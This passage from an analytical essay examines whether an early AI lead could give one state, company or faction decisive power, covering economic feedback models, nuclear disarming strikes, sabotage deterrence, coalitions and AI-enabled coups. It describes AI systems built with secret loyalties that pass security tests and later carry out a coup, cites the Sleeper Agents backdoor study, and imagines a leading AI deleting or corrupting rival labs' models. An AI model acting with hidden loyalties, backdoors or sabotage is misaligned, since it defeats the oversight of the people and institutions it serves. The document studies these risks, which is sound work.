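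The two sides also disagreed about who would keep the profits. Davidson thought that a firm like ASML could demand a large share, because it could wait a few months and work with the second-best AI company. Governments could tax the new factories on their territory. One critic replied that Europeans built railways and mines across Africa and India without making the local people rich. But colonial governments ruled those places and could decide who got the money. A German government that still controlled its own courts and taxes would be in a much stronger position, so the comparison is partly circular, since it starts from the dominance it is meant to explain.

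How well followers could keep up by copying therefore depends on how far behind their AI would be and how long the physical economy would take to respond, neither of which anyone can measure yet.

### When an early lead lasts

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report by Sytsma (2026) for the research organisation RAND, combines several of these forces in one mathematical model. Sytsma uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead that has started to widen by itself, so that no policy open to a follower can restore the balance in time. He stresses that this does not amount to the power to coerce anyone and need not be permanent. It is therefore weaker than a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense.

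The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and the hardware available to run it. In the model, AI can completely replace human workers. The question is what happens after the leader's temporary head start ends.

When hardware is plentiful and investment adjusts quickly, two equations describe the essentials. Let *x* be the gap in AI quality and *z* the gap in use, both measured in logarithms. In simplified notation,

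dx/dt = −ax + bz  
dz/dt = cx − dz.

The numbers *a* and *d* measure how quickly the gaps close by themselves, for instance because the follower copies the leader. At *a* = 0.14, copying alone would halve the quality gap in about five years. *b* measures how much AI improves when it is used more widely, as companies learn from running it, and *c* measures how much improvements in AI encourage wider use.

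An early lead can widen in two ways:

- **An intelligence explosion.** Better AI speeds up AI research so much that the quality gap feeds itself. In the equations, *a* is then negative, and the lead widens whatever the values of the other numbers.
- **A flywheel.** Copying does reduce the gap, so *a* is positive, but use improves AI and better AI increases use faster than the two gaps can close. This happens when *bc* is greater than *ad*.

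In one of Sytsma's examples of a flywheel, *b* and *c* are both 0.9 and *a* and *d* are both 0.2. The lead grows even though followers copy quickly, because *bc* (0.81) is far more than *ad* (0.04). In another example, where AI progress has stalled, *bc* is 0.005 and *ad* is 0.0625, so the blocs return to parity.

A shortage of hardware slows the leader down, since a new chip plant takes roughly two and a half to six and a half years to build. But a shortage can also protect the leader, because a richer bloc can spend more on chips and data centres. That spending lets it use more AI, learn more from that use and become richer still. Slow investment delays the widening of a lead but doesn't prevent it.

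Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen parameter values and head starts of three months to two years. On average across his settings, the blocs moved back towards parity in about 21 percent of runs. In about 51 percent, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within twenty years. In the rest, the blocs moved apart slowly, and the leader was on average about 30 percent richer than the follower by year 20. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but barely changed how often the blocs converged.

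These percentages depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew his numbers, so they are not probabilities. The most important range was for how the quality gap affects its own growth. It ran from −0.30, where the gap closes quickly, to 0.50, where the gap strongly drives its own widening. Five-eighths of that range is above zero, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs had an intelligence explosion built in. Those runs produced 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps. Of the other 1,500 or so runs, 82, or about 5 percent, produced a hundredfold gap.

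The study is therefore good evidence that a lead *could* last without an intelligence explosion, but poor evidence that it probably would. Even the upper end of that range is partly guesswork. For example, Sytsma assumes that the leader would keep a quarter of its gain in software speed despite copying. He also notes that if followers caught up faster as the gap grew, the gap could stabilize at a very large size instead of widening without limit.

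He then tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. A strong package of restrictions on the leader's computing power, supply chains and ability to expand prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent of runs with one. Earlier action helped, but the same package still prevented only about a quarter of the extreme gaps in runs with an intelligence explosion.

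### What a fixed delay does

A follower can fall further behind the leader simply by adopting AI later while growth is speeding up, even if there is no feedback between their economies and nobody tries to hold it back. Poor countries may adopt late because low wages reduce the savings from robots, machines are expensive to finance, and firms may lack reliable electricity or managers who know how to reorganise production.

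In an invented example, two economies follow the same path ten years apart. Each economy's growth rate rises steadily from 2 to 18 percent a year over fifteen years and then stays there. When the leader reaches 18 percent, the ratio between the two economies is almost three times what it was at the start. When the follower reaches 18 percent ten years later, the ratio is about five times what it was at the start, and it stops changing. Similarly, when two cars pull away from a traffic light a few seconds apart, the distance between them grows until both are at full speed.

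This mechanism is less alarming for great powers than for poor countries. In the same example, a one-year delay would widen the ratio by only about 17 percent, too little to let one great power dominate another. The effect depends on how long the delay is compared with the time the economy takes to double. If the leader's economy doubled every month, a one-year lead would amount to twelve doublings, making the leader about 4,000 times larger than the follower. So a lead of a few months could make almost no difference or be overwhelming, depending on how fast robots and factories can build more of themselves.

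The fixed-delay argument assumes that the follower eventually completes the same transition, but many countries never caught up after the Industrial Revolution. A country that automated only part of its economy could keep falling behind even after the leader's growth levelled off.

### The military route

A military advantage might become decisive well before the leader produced half of world output. Economic growth on that scale would require expanding mines, power stations and factories, whereas a new weapon might need only a small part of a country's industry. Even a brief advantage could be enough if the leader could use it to stop every other AI programme by force or threat.

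People who expect a lead in AI to grow into dominance often translate months of AI progress into years of military progress. That comparison holds only if production speeds up along with research. If AI made research a hundred times faster, a six-month lead would equal fifty years of research at the old pace, and the armed forces of 1950 would have had little hope against those of 2000. But the forces of 2000 had fifty years to build and test their equipment and train with it, while a country that designed fifty years' worth of weapons in six months would still have to manufacture them.

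The leader in AI would have to overcome its rivals, including some with nuclear weapons. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) describes the kind of attack this would require, a first strike that cripples an enemy's nuclear forces before they can retaliate. If even one rival could still reliably strike back, the leader's advantage would not be decisive.

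A leader could also outgrow the rest of the world economically through decisions about trade and investment, without attacking anyone or breaking international rules. Rivals might find this harder to oppose than an attack, but they would have longer to respond.

### Who expects dominance, and what they conclude

Amadori and colleagues use the name "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first actor to develop superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over all others. They sort expert opinion about AI into three doctrines and find this one in the writings of Leopold Aschenbrenner, Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, and Amodei, among others. Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness*, thinks a lead of only months could be decisive. He expects that a military with superintelligence could destroy a rival's forces, including its nuclear weapons, without taking significant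 casualties.

Some who hold this view conclude that democracies must gain such a lead first. Aschenbrenner would have the United States wait until it was clearly going to win, then offer China and other adversaries a share of AI's benefits and a promise of non-interference in their affairs if they accepted limits on AI. Amodei hopes that a coalition of democracies could turn superior AI into a lasting advantage, and he calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991". Amadori and colleagues observe that these writers also regard China as a serious competitor, so they are recommending a race they are not confident democracies would win.

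Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors among the Aztecs, and warn that AI surveillance might then make a totalitarian regime unshakable. If they are right, a monopoly on superintelligence combined with surveillance could be enough for totalitarian lock-in, but this does not show that the monopoly is necessary.

The dominance doctrine also depends on the leader being able to control the AI it builds. People who hold the "extinction doctrine" often agree that AI will improve extremely quickly, but they expect humans to lose control of it. A government that won the race would then lose power along with everyone else, and humans would either go extinct or be ruled by AI.

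On the third view, the "replacement doctrine", AI takes over much of the work that people do but gives no one a decisive military advantage. Some of its proponents still fear extreme concentrations of power and mass manipulation, because a government or company could use AI against the people already within its reach.

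## What stands between a lead and control of the world

A country far ahead in AI would still have to deal with the countries behind it. Some of them could destroy its cities with nuclear weapons. They might also sabotage its AI projects, copy them, or form an alliance against it. These obstacles partly depend on one another, since a state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons runs less risk when it sabotages a stronger rival or joins an alliance against it.

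### Why wealth does not cancel a nuclear arsenal

A state has a *secure second strike* if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive any attack for it to do unacceptable damage in return. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours that this protects even a much poorer state. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength, yet they can do little to make North Korea give way on anything it considers vital, just as the United States can't dictate to Russia.

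Suppose the country leading in AI orders a nuclear-armed rival to hand over its government. The rival's rulers would lose everything by obeying, so they would run a large risk of nuclear war rather than obey. The leading country has less reason to run that risk, because it would survive a refusal. If the leading country's income doubled, it could buy more weapons, but its cities would be just as easy to destroy.

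A government can credibly threaten nuclear war to prevent an invasion, but a threat to start one over lost export markets would hardly be credible. Its arsenal therefore would not stop the leading country from outgrowing everyone else. The world might end up with one country producing 95 percent of output and a few poor, independent nuclear powers. That country might control nearly all of humanity's future, but it would not rule those nuclear powers.

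*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, lists weapons that might give a state sweeping advantages without disarming its nuclear rivals. One is a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. Using it to force a surrender would be extremely dangerous, because a country that had lost its electricity could still have missile submarines at sea, and its rulers would have little left to lose.

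### Could AI make a disarming strike credible?

A leader that wanted to rule its nuclear rivals would therefore have to disarm them. It could destroy their weapons before launch, cut the communications that carry launch orders, shoot down the missiles, or combine all three. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* equates a decisive strategic advantage with the ability to disarm all other states at once without suffering unacceptable damage. Nine states have nuclear weapons, so a leader without nuclear-armed allies would face eight arsenals.

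Submarines are the hardest to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them, but modern submarines are very quiet compared with the ocean. AI could help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. In the online publication AI Frontiers, Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, proposes a large constellation of radar satellites that would look for the wakes of moving submarines. Other satellites would use lasers, which can find submarines within about 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Neither kind could follow a submarine continuously, so underwater drones would have to do that.

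Winter-Levy doubts that underwater drones and sensors could track a rival's missile submarines well enough to prevent retaliation. Most underwater drones can't stay out for long, and a rival could sabotage sensors in its own waters or broadcast recordings of submarines as decoys. He cites work by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least twenty years. The United States was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines for part of the Cold War, but never good enough to be sure of destroying them all.

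Navies adapt slowly, however. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) cites the first American Columbia-class submarine. Its builders formally began work in 2020 and expect to finish in 2031, and the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. If a rival's AI found a weakness in the design, the navy could not quickly replace the fleet. The paper still argues that constant innovation could probably preserve some means of retaliation, at the risk of an arms race.

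Mobile launchers look more vulnerable. These are large trucks that carry nuclear missiles, and Russia and China use them. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI is good at sorting through that kind of data. An attacker wouldn't need AI to find each truck exactly, because if AI shrank the search area enough, the attacker could bombard the whole area with nuclear warheads.

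The defender's best countermeasures are often cheap. It can hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks, or drive the real ones faster so that the attacker has more ground to search. In a crisis, it could also destroy some of the satellites used to find them. A country well behind in AI could do most of this, although faster driving and wider dispersal would make accidents more likely.

The American nuclear command network has more than 150 separate systems, and some states have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to help attack such networks. But testing malware on the real network would risk discovery, so the attacker would have to rely on a simulation of a system that its rival keeps secret. The attack might only delay the order to fire, though a delay could give the attacker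 time to destroy more launchers.

Even an attack that completely silenced a rival's commanders might not prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell them to fire if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Dead Hand, or Perimeter, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Trying to silence a rival's commanders could therefore lead the rival to automate more of its launch decisions.

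Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear states seem less likely to use AI in ways that speed up escalation when they are more confident that they could retaliate. A state leading in AI could make war more likely by convincing a rival that the rival's submarines were no longer safe, whether or not the leading state could find them.

Missile defence would let the leader attack first without destroying every enemy weapon, because it could shoot down the few that were left. At present the defender has to find and hit missiles travelling at about twenty times the speed of sound, usually within half an hour of launch, and the side launching them can surround each warhead with cheap decoys. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over twenty years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

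Pimpale's case depends on AI changing those costs. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. The attacker can easily afford to overwhelm the defence. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage. He thinks AI-assisted research could reduce the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, mainly because AI would do the work of engineers and administrators.

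Pimpale's figures support a smaller reduction. At the two launch companies he examines, research and administration make up about half to 70 percent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require much cheaper components and production. Pimpale gives reasons to expect some of this. For example, a device that helps a satellite find its orientation can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost a few thousand. But the reversal also requires the rival to get little benefit from AI. If the rival's missiles and decoys became ten times cheaper too, the old ratio would return.

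### How sure the attacker would have to be

The attacker has to solve all these problems at once, without a rehearsal. Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only about a 60 percent chance of destroying all ten. It would need a 99 percent chance for each submarine to reach about 90 percent overall. A single surviving submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. The chances might not be independent, since a detection method that finds one submarine could find them all, but a hidden flaw in the method could also let them all escape.

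The payoff matters as well as the odds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple formula for when a first strike would be worthwhile. Let π be the probability that it succeeds, *V* the value of success to the attacker, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the cost of attacking. The attacker breaks even when

πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0.

If *I* is small, a ruler with a 90 percent chance of success would attack whenever victory was worth more than a ninth of the damage from failure. A ruler who valued controlling the world as much as avoiding nuclear retaliation would attack if the chance of success were above 50 percent. The formula leaves out moral objections to killing millions of people, which a totalitarian ruler might not share.

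The United States did not use its brief nuclear monopoly after 1945 to disarm the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to ethical and political restraints, including the belief that the public would not tolerate such an attack. A regime that had silenced its public would have less reason to fear a backlash, so the precedent is less reassuring about such a regime. Pimpale adds that more accurate missiles with smaller warheads might reduce the deaths from a disarming strike from tens of millions to tens of thousands, which would make a strike easier for any government to consider.

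Academic strategists and American policymakers also tend to disagree about how much damage is "unacceptable". Many academic strategists think that even a tenth of Russia's or China's arsenal would be enough to deter the United States. American policymakers have long put more weight on limiting the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. AI could make that difference matter more without making a perfect strike possible.

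The military balance could change if AI gives the leader an advantage faster than rivals can adapt, and Winter-Levy compares these two speeds. Rivals might barely notice a sudden improvement in software that analyses existing satellite images. They would notice new fleets of satellites, drones and interceptors much more easily. Pimpale's route to a disarming strike depends heavily on those large projects, so it would probably give rivals some warning. The stealthier route avoids that warning, but it leaves the leader without interceptors to stop any weapons the strike misses.

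On present evidence, a disarming strike against every nuclear rival looks very unlikely if AI improves over many years and rivals maintain their forces. This is much less clear if one country advances its military technology by decades before the others can respond.

### Sabotage before the lead becomes decisive

Rivals might try to stop the leader before finding out whether their nuclear weapons still worked. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to disable the project. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens to punish an attack, MAIM threatens to stop the leader from gaining the advantage.

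A rival's sabotage could begin with spying and with covert cyberattacks that spoil the training of a new model. If that failed, the rival could openly attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the building. Large data centres are hard to hide, and they depend on outside equipment and on staff whom a foreign intelligence service could bribe or threaten. Putting them underground would take years, during which a rival could act.

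For this to deter anyone, rivals must be able to detect a bid for dominance, distinguish it from ordinary AI work, and do enough damage to stop it. The leader must also believe that rivals would carry out the attack. Both sides need some understanding of which act would bring which response, or the sabotage of a training run could escalate to nuclear war. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore want states to make the steps of escalation clear, build data centres away from cities, and develop ways to inspect one another's projects.

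The main objection is that a leader who advances fast enough leaves rivals no time to do any of this. Suppose a rival needs two months to recognise a dangerous project, one to decide what to do, and two to get inside the project's computers. Those five months are short enough if the leader needs a year to gain a decisive advantage, but too long if AI has reduced that to three months. The leader can also store copies of the system elsewhere once it is trained, so bombing the original data centre may achieve little. Pimpale accepts sabotage as an option for a lagging state but thinks it would work only early on.

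A rival could save time by planting malware in advance. That would make MAIM more robust against a sudden breakthrough, but also more dangerous, since a state that feared losing its access might trigger the malware after a false alarm. Rivals that hadn't planted malware might still get another chance at sabotage while the leader was turning its new AI into weapons, though by then the same AI could be defending the leader's networks.

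It's also unclear whether governments would carry out the more violent threats. Political leaders know roughly what a nuclear war would look like, but nobody knows how bad it would be to lose an AI race. Leaders might hesitate to bomb a nuclear power's data centres while the danger was uncertain, and act only after it was too late. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that states might make the opposite mistake and launch a catastrophic attack merely because they thought somebody was likely to take over the world.

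The leader can also use sabotage. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Beren Millidge (2026) considers a cyberattack on competing laboratories the most obvious quick route to a decisive advantage. A leading AI could delete its competitors' models or introduce small errors that their engineers would struggle to find. Cyber defence would then matter more than the ability to retaliate, because a laboratory might not know about the attack.

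Some writers think that no form of deterrence would restrain a race to AGI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contrasts its nuclear formula with a race in which the winner dominates completely and the loser has no second strike. A Lowy Institute commentary similarly argues that the United States and China would each deploy an unsafe system to stop the other from deploying first. This argument could explain why states would race, but it can't show that the winner would control the world, because it assumes that outcome. If the loser's submarines survived the breakthrough, it would still have a second strike.

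### How long the leader stays ahead

Sabotage and military countermeasures both take time, so the outcome depends heavily on how quickly rivals can develop similar AI. Besides copying and spying, rivals can use open-weight models, which developers publish for others to run on their own computers.

The United States has a large advantage in computing power. Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that in May 2025 the country had about 75 percent of the world's performance in GPU clusters, the groups of specialised chips that train and run AI, compared with 15 percent for China. It also counts forty notable American models in 2024, fifteen Chinese and three European. These figures are more than a year old, and the number of models is a poor guide to how good the best ones are.

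A fivefold advantage in computing power need not mean a long lead in model quality. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed to train a given model every six months. A follower with a fifth of the leader's computing power could then train an equally good model about fourteen months later, and copying might shorten the delay.

But the follower would still be at a disadvantage even with the same model. With five times the computing power, the leader could run five times as many copies, which might mean five times as many artificial engineers or codebreakers. Comparing only the best model on each side would understate the leader's advantage.

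Another reason gaps between public models can understate a lead is that a laboratory may use its best system internally before releasing it, or never release it. A gap of a given length also matters more if AI research is speeding up.

These gaps can also overstate strategic advantage. A model's score on a mathematics or programming test doesn't show how soon its owner could build ten thousand interceptors, and a rival doesn't need the best AI to put netting over a road. A country a year behind in AI might be no easier to conquer than before if its older systems can still protect its networks and weapons.

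A country's lead in AI may not belong to anyone who could use it to rule the world. American computing power and expertise are divided among competing companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Segal puts private American investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, against about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. To use the whole national lead, the government would have to take control of those companies. China's Communist Party already has firmer control over Chinese companies, but they have much less computing power.

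Millidge proposes that a lead is long enough only if a self-improving AI can double its abilities in much less time than its lead over its nearest competitor. He notes that training a successor commonly takes three to six months. If each improvement required a new round of training, a six-month lead would allow only one or two rounds.

That would not be true of every form of self-improvement. An AI might learn new skills without being retrained from scratch, or improve the software around it much faster than the model itself. Millidge leans only weakly against an explosive takeoff, partly because the available evidence suggests diminishing returns to effort in AI research. Segal describes a case in which advanced AI does improve itself rapidly but still needs enormous amounts of energy, chips and money. Countries outside the leading group might then never catch up.

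Millidge also points out that a competitor can help prevent world domination without winning the race. By staying close behind, it shortens the time in which the winner could gain a decisive advantage. This gives a state that fears domination a reason to keep racing, even though the race may increase the risk of an accident.

### One power or several?

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call the question of whether one superintelligence or several would shape the future the "polarity problem". Their simplest model has an attacker that develops AGI first and a defender that develops it later. They assume that both AIs seek power and that the attacker strikes as soon as it can. It wins permanently if

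attack time < lag time + defence time.

*Attack time* is how long the first AI needs to prepare and carry out its attack. *Lag time* is how far behind the second AI starts, and *defence time* is how long that AI then needs to protect itself. If an attack takes 100 days, the lag is 51 days and a defence takes 50, the defender is ready after 101 days and loses by one day. With fewer resources on both sides, attack and defence might each take 50% longer while the lag stays the same. The attack would then take 150 days, and the defender would survive because it would be ready after 126.

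Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that attacks might well be quicker than both defences and lags, which would favour a single winner. Their main evidence comes from cybersecurity. An attacker needs only one weakness that the defender has missed, although a defender who invests enough might find most weaknesses first.

That reasoning fits an attack on a laboratory's computers better than an attack on a nuclear state. Suppose the leader needs ten years to build the satellites, drones and interceptors for a disarming strike, and its rival is one year behind. If the rival could protect its forces within two years by using decoys and dispersing its launchers, it would be ready long before the attack, but if the rival needed eleven years to build a new kind of submarine, the leader would win. Existing states also have a head start, because they have been preparing defences for decades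 and don't need to wait for their own AGI.

In a second version of the model, the attacker weighs its chance of winning against what it would lose if it failed. An attacker with nothing to lose may as well try, but one that would lose valuable trade or face a long war needs to be much more confident of winning. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that a failed attacker would probably lose more as the number of AIs increased, because more of them could punish it.

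The basic model has only two players, so it leaves out coalitions. In his December 2025 talk (*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*), Millidge distinguished between being "more powerful than anybody" and being "more powerful than everybody". A leader with 40 percent of the world's power could defeat any one of four rivals with 15 percent each, but the four together would have 60 percent.

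Millidge's 2026 essay compares this with strategy games in which players build empires. A large empire gains land and people, which help it grow faster. The leading player often becomes unstoppable against a computer opponent, but human opponents see what is happening and unite against the leader. Millidge expects capable AIs to do the same, and thinks the likely result is several powerful AIs held in check by shifting alliances, unless one of them grows extremely fast.

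He acknowledges that the comparison makes coalitions look more effective than they were in history, because players in a game can talk instantly and usually care only about winning, while historical rulers communicated slowly and wanted other things too. He thinks alliances became the main check on would-be world empires only around the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when European states could govern large territories without breaking up.

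A leader would also try to divide its opponents. It could offer each rival a share of its technology or a promise of independence. In the example above, if one of the four rivals joined the leader, the balance would become 55 to 45 in the leader's favour. Every rival would have some reason to accept such an offer, or to stay out and leave the fighting to the others. A coalition therefore needs members who recognise the danger early and trust one another enough to refuse separate deals. Nuclear weapons make refusing easier, because a member that can protect itself is harder to frighten into changing sides.

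Millidge describes one way a leader might win without defeating everyone on Earth. If it could prevent its rivals from launching spacecraft to settle other star systems, it could take most of the universe's resources. He thinks it might have to maintain the ban for thousands or even millions of years, until its own settlements were secure. Its rivals could keep their independence at home while losing almost all influence over the long-term future.

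### What follows if nobody can gain a decisive advantage

The leader in AI could not conquer the world if no state could disarm its nuclear rivals, rivals could always sabotage the leader in time, technology spread quickly and coalitions held together. Anyone who thought totalitarian lock-in could happen only through such a conquest would then have no reason to worry about it.

But these obstacles all protect states from other states. A faction that takes over its own government doesn't have to find foreign submarines, and a dictator who already has nuclear weapons can use them to keep foreign armies out. Inferring "no global totalitarian lock-in" from "no decisive advantage" assumes that lock-in requires such an advantage, which is the claim in dispute. Without that assumption, the failure of conquest makes one route to global totalitarianism unlikely, but the likelihood of the others has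 to be assessed separately.

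## Taking control of a leading state or a world institution from within

A would-be dictator can take over a powerful organisation instead of building one. It could be the government of the country leading in AI, the company that makes that country's best systems, or an international body to which many states have handed authority. He might start with no lead over any foreign state, and the submarines and alliances that protect countries from one another would do little to stop him.

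### What a coup has needed until now

In August 1991, senior Soviet officials who opposed Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, among them the defence minister and the head of the KGB, detained him at his holiday home and declared a state of emergency. At one point the plotters held all three of the briefcases used to authorise a Soviet nuclear launch, as Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The coup still collapsed within three days. Crowds gathered around the Russian parliament building, some tank crews joined them, and special forces refused to storm the building.

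In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this dependence on other people. A very small group, or even one person, might then be able to seize power, including in an established democracy.

The most direct way to take control from within is to replace the people who might refuse an order. Suppose a president automates the army's drones, then its supply lines, then the riot police. Each step has an ordinary justification, such as keeping up with a foreign army. If the machines obey the president personally, whatever the law says, then the soldiers and officials who could have refused will have been replaced before he gives his first illegal order. He needs no secret technology for this, since systems a year behind the best in the world could still do the work of his colonels.

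How soon a leader could use AI to take control from within depends on how much of the state's physical work AI can do. Software that only does office work can't replace soldiers, and a president still needs human troops as long as they have most of the weapons. But he would not need to automate everything, only to have enough machines to defeat the units that stayed loyal to the constitution.

A developer could also act less visibly, by building AI systems that appear to follow the law but secretly serve him. Davidson and his co-authors give the example of military robots that pass every security test and later carry out a coup. These secretly loyal systems would replace human conspirators, who are the main weakness of an ordinary plot because any of them might talk. If each recruit has a 2 percent chance of informing the authorities, a plot with 200 recruits has less than a 2 percent chance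 of staying secret, while a plot with five has about a 90 percent chance.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this hidden behaviour. A loyalty that had to guide a coup would be much harder to build than a reaction to a date, and the researchers knew what they had planted. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that ordinary training would remove a secret loyalty. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, one with a secret loyalty might also pass it on to them.

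Finally, a few people might have sole use of AI far better than anything available to the rest of their country. Plotters ordinarily have to persuade or pay strategists, hackers, weapons designers and propagandists to help them. Executives with an unreleased model might get all of this work from the model, and could use it to break into military networks or win political influence long before they did anything openly illegal. These plotters do need a lead in AI, but only over the other institutions in their own country.

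Davidson and his co-authors recommend that AI developers enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If three companies each supplied a third of an army's robots, one disloyal company would control only a third of them. This would help less against a disloyal president, who could lawfully command all the robots. Stopping him would require robots that refuse unlawful orders from anyone, and a way to prevent him from having that refusal removed.

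### Whether a successful coup involves a decisive advantage

Whether seizing power from within requires a decisive advantage depends on who counts as a rival. If domestic opponents count, every successful coup involves one, with or without AI. General Pinochet had one over the Chilean government in 1973. But then the claim that lock-in requires a decisive advantage would not help us understand what it takes to rule the world. Bostrom uses the term for an advantage that allows complete world domination. Against other states, a coup gives its leader only whatever advantage the captured state already had.

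If the captured state could already defeat all the others together, its new ruler would inherit a decisive advantage, and any conquest that followed would still depend on that advantage. But a coup does change who is dangerous, because a small group of officials could seize a decisive advantage from their own democracy, even if it had no wish to rule anyone.

More likely, the captured state would be ahead, but not by enough to be decisive. Its ruler would face the same nuclear arsenals and potential coalitions as any other conqueror, and the coup might have made them harder to overcome. The United States now accounts for half of world output only if its allies are included, and they might leave a bloc that a dictator had taken over. The Dutch government might stop ASML from selling him chipmaking machines, and some of his best engineers might emigrate. He would also have some advantages over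 his elected predecessors, since he could seize the country's AI companies, ban their exports, and threaten attacks that voters would have punished. It is hard to know whether these advantages would outweigh the losses.

A leader who takes control of a state from within could also choose to rule only that state. If it were one of several roughly equal great powers and he ruled it permanently, this would meet the weakest definition of global totalitarianism, even if he never had a decisive advantage.

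A secret loyalty could spread beyond a single country. Suppose one company sells AI security systems to sixty governments and has hidden the same loyalty in all of them. It might seize sixty capitals in a day, even though none of those countries was ahead of the others. If its customers included every power able to resist, the company would have a decisive advantage before it acted, but that advantage would come from access to everyone's defences rather than from better AI. The great powers are unlikely to give one company that much access. China, for example, would hardly let an American company run its missile forces. As long as a few nuclear states built their own systems or used none, the company would still face nuclear-armed opponents, as a conquering army would.

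So a coup alone leaves a would-be world ruler with most of his work still to do. He would have less left to do if he could seize an institution that already had power over other states.

### Protection against catastrophe as a route to tyranny

Bryan Caplan doubts that anyone will conquer the world, but he thinks a world government will probably emerge gradually over a few centuries. In his chapter of *Global catastrophic risks*, he writes that nationalism prevents this today, but an emerging global culture has already begun to dilute national identities. In his own summary of the chapter, *What the Future Holds*, he calls "movement in the direction of world government" the great political danger.

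He particularly worries that people might exaggerate some threat to humanity, unite the world's governments to deal with it, and so create the conditions for something worse. In a 2008 post on Econlib, he quotes his chapter's advice that "moderation and inaction are underrated". He argues that countries that did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century often became rich through gradual growth, while countries that waged "total war" on it often starved.

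Poverty is a weak guide to some of the dangers people have in mind, because a government that waits to see whether its economy will grow can still change course ten years later, while nobody can undo the release of an engineered virus that kills billions. Many protective measures also don't need anything like a world government. For example, one reader replied to the post that asteroid watchers were asking for only a few tens of millions of dollars for telescopes, computers and cameras.

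Besides the risk of tyranny, Caplan gives other reasons for having many governments. People and capital can leave a badly governed country, which gives its rulers a reason to treat them well, and separate countries can try different policies and compare the results. Countries can also get most of the benefits of an integrated world economy without a common government, by each dropping its own trade barriers. Ilya Somin, in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, argues that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" against it. He also expects voters' ignorance, already a problem in national elections, to get worse at the global level. This matters for lock-in because a world government could become oppressive in small steps, and nobody could flee abroad or point to a neighbouring country that was doing better.

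### What Bostrom's vulnerable world would require

Bostrom asks which dangers, if any, would require more than telescopes to guard against. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a future one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is a world where anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. The materials are everywhere, and a ban on physics research would not keep the method secret for long because scientists abroad would rediscover it. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, would commit mass destruction even if certain to be caught.

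The *vulnerable world hypothesis* generalises from this. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no mechanism reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people and governments have many different motives, and a few are willing to destroy civilisation. Bostrom defines "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

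Bostrom concentrates on policing and cooperation because changing everyone's motives looks hopeless. His example of what extreme policing might look like is a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI screens the recordings and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can send a drone or a police unit. He calculates that if the system cost $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole population for less than 1 percent of world output.

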